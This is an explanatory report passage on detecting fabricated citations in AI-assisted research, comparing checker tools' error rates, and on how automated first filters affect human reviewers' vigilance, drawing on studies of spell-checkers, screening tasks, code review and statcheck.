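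Neralla and colleagues ran the tool on GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS citations. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Two of the six wrongly verified citations had the same title score, author score and total as the first row of the table, and the paper on speculative decoding may be one of them. In two others, the tool could not read the authors. It substitutes the title score for any missing field, so a high title score also counted as the author score. The last two combined a real title with mostly or entirely genuine authors.

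Author scores were much better evidence of fabrication than title scores. Among the 100 fabrications, the average title score was 62 and the average author score was 8. Neralla and colleagues therefore suggest giving authors more weight, marking any reference with a low or missing author score as "partial", or rejecting any reference whose authors don't match. Any of these changes would also have to allow for misspelt names and authors who have changed their names.

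### Genuine references that look fake

A lookup raises a false alarm when it cannot find a work that exists. Many books, theses, archival documents and older articles are missing from the databases, and so are some very recent papers. ICLR's organisers also had to deal with translated titles, like the one in the table.

Typing errors are less of a problem if the tool accepts approximate matches. GPTZero's example of an ordinary mistake is "Deep leaning" for "Deep learning", which differs by one letter. But a tool that allows small differences may also accept an invented title that is a word or two away from a real one.

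The software can also misread the reference. In early 2026 a preprint reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models were untraceable "phantoms". The revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports that none of the 939 supposed phantoms was fabricated. The original program took references from PDF files and, among other errors, copied extra text onto the end of valid DOIs, so that they no longer worked.

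İlter repeated the audit with the papers' source files, checked doubtful cases by hand, and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references (0.14%). The first program had missed all 13, nine of them because it had extracted no references from the papers containing them. Nine of the 13 combined a real work's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and an automatic comparison of authors caught only two of those nine. Comparing authors helped much more with the NeurIPS fabrications, but GPTZero's software had already found those.

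Searching a second database can find many of the cited works that a checker could not match in the first. *Testing Our Foundations* reports 904 references to computing education venues that its software could not link to publications of the ACM, a society of computer scientists. A title search in Semantic Scholar found matches for all but 239. The paper counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches by hand found no valid record and some of the reference's details were verifiably false. It did not count references that were merely incomplete.

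### Tests of the tools

Three studies from 2026, including the one that reported the AtomGPT results, give error rates for tools that people can use. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 467 faulty and 2,889 correct references from real papers. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five tools on 33 problematic and 71 correct references from three documents.

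| Tool | Tested by | Bad references caught | Good references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomGPT checker | Neralla and colleagues | 94% | Not measured |
| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 72% | 47% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% |
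| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |

The AtomGPT result comes from a test with no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would score 100%. The test may also be too easy, because GPTZero's software had already found all the fabrications in it. Fabrications that lookups tend to miss are probably not in the test.

CiteAudit did best in a test designed by its own developers, so the result calls for some caution. GPTZero advertises that it catches 99% of flawed citations, but it caught only 72% in this test. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Shi and colleagues label a reference as fake if any important field is wrong, while GPTZero deliberately ignores ordinary mistakes. GPTZero acknowledges that its false-alarm rate is higher because its software flags anything it cannot find online.

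Badalova and Mayr's sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references come from one document. Their definition of "problematic" is broad and includes a wrong venue or publication status. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the good references than of the problematic ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart. The tool is designed for papers in one conference's format, which may explain the result.

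Real reference lists are much harder to check than tidy test data. In the CiteAudit study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a set built from clean records, but it flagged 1,379 (48%) of the 2,889 taken from actual papers. Anyone choosing a tool should therefore try it on the kind of documents it will check.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared the simplest fixed rule, which tested only whether a reference's DOI worked, with twelve language models working from memory. The rule flagged 4% of genuine references but caught only 22% of fabricated ones. The models caught 48% to 92% of the fabricated references, with false-alarm rates from 5% to 70%. Many of the models were more likely to flag papers published after their training. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on a newer set of references.

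Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases did not solve this problem. With up to five searches per reference, it caught 97% of the fabrications but still flagged 48% of the genuine works. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from one database or another. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a work only if several databases lack it, or if the details contradict a record.

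Kim and colleagues also tested their rule-based program, bibtex-updater, as a first filter. It settled the clear cases, and a language model with search tools examined the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, this combination caught 99% of the fabrications and flagged 4% of the genuine references. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test.

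This comparison also depends on what counts as a fabricated citation. Some of the citations the test labels as fabricated are real works with the wrong details. If flagging those counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater does better alone than in the combination. Conferences have not agreed on whether a real paper with the wrong venue is a fabricated citation or just a mistake.

### The work left for people

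Even a good tool raises mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references are fabricated, the best of the independent tools they tested would find one real fabrication for every six to ten flags, and the worst would find one for every 35 flags or more.

The true share is often far below 2%, though estimates differ widely. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports on an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 likely fabrications among 97.1 million references, or 0.004%. Badalova and Mayr contrast this with an estimate of 0.27% for 2025 by Zhao and colleagues, who used the same archive, PubMed Central. The *Lancet* audit covered only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, required evidence of a mismatch in each case, and included years before 2025, when fabrications were rarer. Zhao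 and colleagues estimated how far the share of untraceable titles had risen since language models became common.

Suppose a conference has 20,000 papers with 50 references each, and 0.5% of the references are fabricated. A checker that catches 95% of the fabrications and flags 5% of the genuine works would produce 4,750 correct flags and 49,750 false alarms. At two minutes per flag, people would need about 1,800 hours to sort them. Looking up all one million references by hand would take more than 33,000 hours, so the checker would save about 95% of that time.

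That saving is mostly theoretical, because reviewers did not look up every reference before. Compared with what they did, the checker adds 1,800 hours of work and finds errors that would otherwise have appeared in print. It would also flag nearly every paper. If false alarms are independent, a paper with 50 genuine references has only an 8% chance of avoiding one.

ICLR's experience was similar. Its software searched several databases and the web, and the organisers describe its false-alarm rate as significant. The area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, checked the flagged references first, and the programme chairs then checked every one again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. The organisers do not say how long this took or how many papers they rejected for fabricated references.

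Nobody seems to have measured how much reviewing time these tools save. GPTZero says its software greatly reduces reviewers' work but gives no times. It also claims that checking a report by the consulting firm Deloitte would have saved about $5,000 per citation. That figure seems to be the $98,000 at stake divided by the report's 19 fabrications, so it doesn't measure reading time.

Russinovich and colleagues paid about four cents per paper for computing in one large scan. At that rate, checking all of ICLR's submissions would cost less than $800. Nearly all of the expense comes from people sorting the flagged citations.

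### Whether a bad reference should sink a paper

In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reports that the conference's organisers responded to GPTZero's findings by saying that a bad reference need not invalidate a paper. That is true of many of the 53 papers, because a garbled citation does not make an experiment wrong. In one case, the authors told GPTZero that they had made a mistake in generating a reference, and supplied the real paper they had meant to cite.

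The organisers of ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, are stricter. They describe a citation as a formal claim about how two works are related, and say a fabricated one compromises the whole document. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) had found fabricated references in nearly 300 papers from ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 ACL checked papers it had already accepted. Software flagged suspicious references, experts confirmed which were fabricated, and the conference rejected more than 100 papers. Their authors must use the normal resubmission process.

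In the ironically titled blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica asks whether conferences should retract papers with fabricated references or let the authors correct them. The number of fabrications seems a reasonable guide. Ansari found that 92% of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two, while the rest had between four and thirteen. One garbled reference may be an accident, but thirteen suggest that nobody checked the reference list, and perhaps not the rest of the paper either.

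Some publishers already make this distinction. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Taylor & Francis sends articles with doubtful references back to their authors. It usually rejects an article if such references make up more than a small share of the total or undermine the article as a whole. PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

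ICLR requires authors to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for whatever the models write. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* report that the preprint server arXiv will ban researchers who use hallucinated references.

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Federal courts already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing a filing, so the judge needed no new rule. Neralla and colleagues note that commercial legal tools advertised as free of invented cases have also produced them.

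### Whether the work supports the claim

None of these tools, including CiteAudit, checks whether the cited work supports the sentence that cites it. A reference can therefore pass every lookup and still be useless as evidence, like the barley article in the fertiliser example.

Suppose an AI system writes that speculative decoding makes language models three times faster, and correctly cites the paper by Leviathan, Kalman and Matias. The reference passes a check that the cited work exists, but the claim is too strong, because the paper's abstract reports a speed-up of two to three times for one model. Anyone who opened the paper would notice this within minutes.

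Such errors are much more common in AI answers than fabricated references are in published papers. In 2025 researchers at Stanford published SourceCheckup, a test of how well language models support their medical answers. It covered seven models and 800 questions, and a language model compared each statement with its source. Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. Doctors who assessed a sample largely agreed with these verdicts.

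Kosmos, the research system described at the start, had a smaller share of unsupported literature statements. But its test covered different fields and used different methods, so the lower share is weak evidence of progress, and the systems in both tests are now out of date.

Software can speed up this kind of check but cannot settle it. If the AI system has to quote the passage it relies on, a simple text search can confirm that the passage appears in the source. The grader can then read one paragraph instead of a whole article. The search cannot show whether the passage supports the claim, or whether the next paragraph retracts it. *CiteCheck (2026)*, a tool for AI-written scientific reports, uses a language model to compare references with retrieved records, but it still only checks whether the two match.

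Some claims take more expertise to check than others. A patient reader can find a reported percentage in a table, but it takes a doctor to judge whether a clinical trial supports a treatment for a different group of patients, and a mathematician to judge whether a lemma covers the case at hand. Russinovich and colleagues chose to study references partly because judging technical statements often requires an expert, whereas anyone can check whether a work exists.

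It almost always takes a specialist to judge whether a work is the right one to cite. The paper on speculative decoding is a good source for the method, but a group at DeepMind published essentially the same idea a few months later. A fair account of the method's origins would mention both, and only a reader who knows the field would notice that one is missing. ACL expects authors to confirm that every source exists and is relevant, but its check of the accepted papers covered only existence.

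Software can warn a grader that a cited study has been retracted, because Crossref, a database that many lookup tools already search, includes records of retracted papers. A specialist still has to decide whether the claim depends on the study, since an author may be citing it because it was retracted.

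## How reviewers behave when a checker has run first

The savings calculated so far assume that people read as carefully after a checker has run as they would without one. A grader who no longer has to recompute p-values might pay more attention to the experiment's design, but might also see that the numbers are fine and read the rest less carefully. Most of the evidence on this comes from human-written work, and some of it is much older than the AI systems in the earlier cases.

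### Spell-checkers and the errors they miss

In a 2005 experiment, Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word underlined, five that it missed (including "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it underlined. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker readers by their verbal scores on university admission tests.

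Microsoft Word's checker helped readers correct the errors it underlined, and on those errors the weaker readers did as well as the stronger ones. But both groups also acted on its false alarms and introduced errors into correct text. Stronger readers working without the checker did best on the errors it missed. When they used it, they left about twice as many of those errors uncorrected and did no better than the weaker readers.

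The San Mateo Daily Journal reports error totals for 33 undergraduates, apparently from the first part of the study. The stronger readers averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while the weaker readers averaged 12.3 and 17. The researchers planted only 15 passages, so the totals must include something else, perhaps errors the students introduced themselves.

This result counts against using a checker as a first filter, because the readers whose performance fell most were the ones best able to find what the checker had missed. However, the study had only 65 students, split into four groups, and they had little reason to care about the letter. They were also looking for the same kinds of error as the software, which made it tempting to rely on Word.

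Relying on a checker is less risky when it catches every error of the kind it checks for. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, a reader can sensibly stop looking for invalid steps. A reviewer who stops looking for bugs because the unit tests pass is behaving like the students, since tests find only some bugs. Even with Lean, a reader could go wrong by also trusting that the formal statement is the intended one, which the kernel can't check.

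### When errors become rare

A filter could also make people worse at finding errors simply because it leaves fewer of them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold. Later experiments found the same effect when people searched for a letter T among Ls. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

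*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too soon. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

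In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, 300 contain a detectable error before the filter runs. Afterwards, 30 of the remaining 716 do, or about one in 24. Suppose that graders miss 10% of these errors when they are common and 40% when they are rare. They would miss 30 errors without the filter and 12 with it, so the filter is still well worth having for the errors it was built to find.

For errors that the checker's rule doesn't cover, the grader's miss rate can rise less before the filter does more harm than good. In the example, 200 outputs contain an error that only a specialist would recognise, and about 143 of them reach the grader. At a miss rate of 10%, 20 of these errors would get past a grader without the filter and 14 with it. The filter would lose this advantage if it raised the grader's miss rate above 14%. If the AI system repaired the rejected outputs and sent them back with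 these errors still in place, any rise in the miss rate would let more errors through than having no filter.

It isn't clear that the miss rate would rise. Expert-only errors are still in 20% of the outputs, although the share with any error falls from 44% to about 23%. The effect would depend on whether frequent errors of one kind keep people alert to another kind. Wolfe and colleagues later found that adding common targets didn't help people find rare ones. That suggests, indirectly, that removing common errors would not make people much worse at finding the others.

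*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that making an AI system more accurate makes errors rare, just as filtering does, and so can raise the cost of verifying its work. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as an AI system gets more accurate. Both arguments are theoretical, but they are consistent with the search experiments.

Reading a proof differs from scanning a suitcase in ways that probably weaken the effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a related distinction between watching for signals that appear briefly and examining an image that stays until the expert moves on. A proof stays on the page too, but its reader also has to follow the argument, while a screener can decide that a suitcase contains no knife without any similar reasoning. A reader who can't get from line 11 to line 12 will stop there,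 whether or not they expected an error. But experienced mathematicians skip steps that look routine, and a long run of correct proofs could encourage them to skip more.

Checking a reference list is much more like searching a suitcase, because an invented entry looks like its neighbours and nothing forces the reader to stop at it. Lookup software can do that search, but if it raises many false alarms, reviewers may then have to search the flags for real fabrications. In the earlier example of a conference with a million references, only about one in eleven flags would be a fabrication, which is rare enough for the effect to appear in the laboratory. But reviewers can look up each flagged reference instead of judging it at a glance.

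### How much a static analyser saves

Programmers hope that software will catch the dull problems and leave reviewers free to think about the logic. In their 2017 paper *Evaluating How Static Analysis Tools Can Reduce Code Review Effort*, Singh, Sekar and colleagues measured how much of reviewers' work a static analyser could take over. They took 274 comments that reviewers had written on 92 proposed changes to 23 popular Java projects, then ran the analyser PMD on the same files. PMD flagged the same issue in 43 cases (15.7%) and gave no warning about the code in nearly all the others.

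The matching comments were mostly about small things, such as missing documentation or a variable that the programmer should have marked as unchangeable. Singh and colleagues suggest four more rules that would cover another 17% of the comments. Some are easy to automate, such as a warning about code that somebody has disabled but not deleted. Others are doubtful. For example, one comment asks for a more descriptive error message, which a fixed rule can't easily judge.

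These percentages are shares of comments, so they don't measure how much time reviewers would save. Reviewers still have to read the code, and pointing out a missing comment takes little time. PMD also produced 735 warnings, about 16 that no reviewer had mentioned for every one that matched a reviewer's comment. The researchers therefore want contributors to run the tool before submitting code, which means contributors sort through the warnings instead of reviewers. That is a real burden for human volunteers, but an AI system can go through 735 warnings easily, so the idea suits AI-written code better than the human-written code it was tested on.

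There is less evidence on what reviewers do with the attention they save. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) examined projects that build and test each change automatically. Only 40% of the changes with a build were reviewed, and whether a change was reviewed was related to its build result. The study suggests that reviewers feel more confident taking on code that has passed, which would mean they were already using the build as a first filter.

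*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) examined how people review tests on GitHub, where automated checks are common, and compared the results with an earlier study of Gerrit, another reviewing platform. On GitHub, 55% of comments were about superficial improvements, compared with 35% on Gerrit, and reviewers paid less attention to defects. But Gerrit requires a review before code is merged, while GitHub leaves this to the project, so the automated checks may have had nothing to do with the difference.

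### Reviews that start from a list of faults

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on how a machine's findings direct reviewers' attention. They planted faults in six small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. They asked each developer to review three programs: one from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a supposedly automatic list of every planted fault.

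| | Nothing supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers' final reviews identified 50%. The final figure would have been about 71% if the developers had searched as well as they did when starting from scratch and had found faults independently of GPT-4. Instead, they kept most of GPT-4's points, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and reported few other planted faults. In one program, GPT-4 missed that the code for hexadecimal numbers used base 8 instead of base 16. A unit test with a single well-chosen number would have caught this.

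The complete list didn't save time either, because the developers checked each point before accepting it. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. GPT-4 is also very old now, and as an LLM judge it gives opinions that a person has to assess, while a failed unit test needs less interpretation. Still, any list of faults, including a static analyser's, seems likely to narrow attention in the same way, since it shows people where to look.

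### statcheck in psychology journals

In *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, a podcast interview from the Association for Psychological Science, Michèle Nuijten, who helped create statcheck, calls it a spell checker for statistics. She points out that peer reviewers could spot the inconsistencies themselves, since the numbers are on the page, but they don't. About half of the articles with results that statcheck could read had at least one inconsistent p-value.

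Two journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, made statcheck part of peer review. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared them with two similar journals that did not use it, covering more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change and over 147,000 test results. Inconsistencies between reported and recomputed p-values fell considerably more steeply in the journals with statcheck, as did the more serious inconsistencies, where the recomputed p-value falls on the other side of .05.

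The journals were not chosen at random, and editors who introduce statcheck may also be tightening other standards. The researchers also measured the improvement with statcheck itself, which is a fair test of whether authors correct what the tool flags but can't show whether reviewers became more or less careful about anything else. Over-reliance on the tool can do little harm for inconsistent p-values, because reviewers were hardly checking them before.

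A clean result can mislead an editor, because the checker may have found nothing to check. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* cites a scan of 39,717 articles in which only 42% had results that statcheck could read. An editor who sees no warnings needs to know how many numbers the tool checked, if any.

A clean result can also hide a worse error than the ones statcheck looks for. Researchers who run many tests should usually correct their p-values, but statcheck may flag corrected values as errors and doesn't flag a missing correction. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, the median paper had 11 test results, but only 0.3% of papers mentioned Bonferroni, the best-known correction. If none of 11 independent tests has a real effect behind it, there is a 43% chance that at least one will look significant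 at the usual threshold. A reviewer has to know some statistics to notice the missing correction, and a clean statcheck report gives no reason to look for it. The critique *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024) concludes that better software could read more reporting styles but could not replace a knowledgeable reader.

### AI output marked as tested or verified

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code and less persuaded by tests of it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human and AI-written patches. Sixty-one per cent wanted more evidence for the AI patches. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI patch, compared with 19.4% for a human one. Fewer accepted test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI patches than for human ones, and more wanted to reason through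 the critical cases themselves (55.2%, compared with 28.5% for human patches).

How much people say they trust a checked system may not match how they act. Tausch (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. One group learned that the adviser was formally verified to consider their preferences. This barely changed how much they said they trusted it, yet they tended to invest more. The difference in investment may be due to chance, and choosing an investment differs from reviewing a proof. Still, the result is a reason to measure what graders do as well as what they report.

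Experiments on AI-written code have mostly tested the effect of saying who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues describe one with 385 developers, in which labeling code as human- or AI-written had no clear effect, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect changes. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that developers read code labeled as AI-written as thoroughly as human code, but focused more on its quality than on whether its logic was correct.

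There seems to be no published experiment in which only some reviewers learn that AI code has passed its tests. METR's maintainers all knew that the patches had passed some tests, so their verdicts can't show whether knowing this affects reviewers' judgment. Such an experiment would be easy to run by giving all reviewers the same faulty patches and showing half of them a green tick.

A reader who sees a "verified" mark on a proof also has to know what the software verified. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that translates students' written proofs into Lean and reports in ordinary language which steps are valid. They argue that a student can trust this feedback only after confirming that the tool formalised the reasoning the student intended, so the tool lets students click on any step to see how it was interpreted.

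Showing people more of what the software assumed does not necessarily make them more accurate at finding errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to check AI agents' work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Explanations can similarly increase trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers who received no explanation for an AI reviewer's recommendations trusted and followed them least. Whether this lower trust is a drawback depends on how often the recommendations are wrong.

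### Hiding the verdict

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automatic review only after the human reviewer has finished. Experiments cited in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) support this. People who saw a language model's answer first tended to agree with it even when it was demonstrably wrong. In other experiments, cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), people relied less on an AI system if they had to work on the task before seeing its answer, but this took more effort.

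Hiding the result also defeats part of the purpose of a first filter, because graders can skip a check only if they know software has done it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) similarly objects that hiding a model's scores leaves the expert without any support. It proposes instead having experts decide what an answer must contain and using AI only to look for it.

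One compromise is to show graders the results of complete checks before grading starts and the results of partial checks later. A Lean kernel's verdict can come first, because graders should not spend time rechecking individual steps. A static analyser's warnings can wait until the grader has read the code. Waiting would not save reading time, but the grader would search the whole program before seeing the warnings, which could then add to what the grader found.

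### Planted errors and rewards

Airport security and medical screening have the same problem with rare targets, and researchers have tried many remedies. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of trials with many targets, in which people got feedback on their accuracy, improved the detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting "catch trials", cases with a known answer, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

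*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* proposes the same idea for people who review AI labels, with deliberately wrong labels mixed in among the real ones and rewards for finding them, but it doesn't measure the effect. Long outputs would make this slow. If each output takes an hour to grade, twenty planted ones would take each grader twenty hours. The results would still show how many errors each grader misses, which is useful even if the exercise doesn't make anyone more alert. The planted errors would have to resemble those that get past the checker, so a specialist would need to write them.

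Paying people for accuracy has had mixed results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity still affected performance more than reward did. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found no consistent benefit from a bonus among 2,784 participants, who checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports.

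Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Participants who had to correct each figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag the error. A grading form that requires a paragraph of explanation for every rejection but only a click for every approval could therefore let more errors through. Graders could instead flag errors with one click and leave the explanation or repair to someone else.
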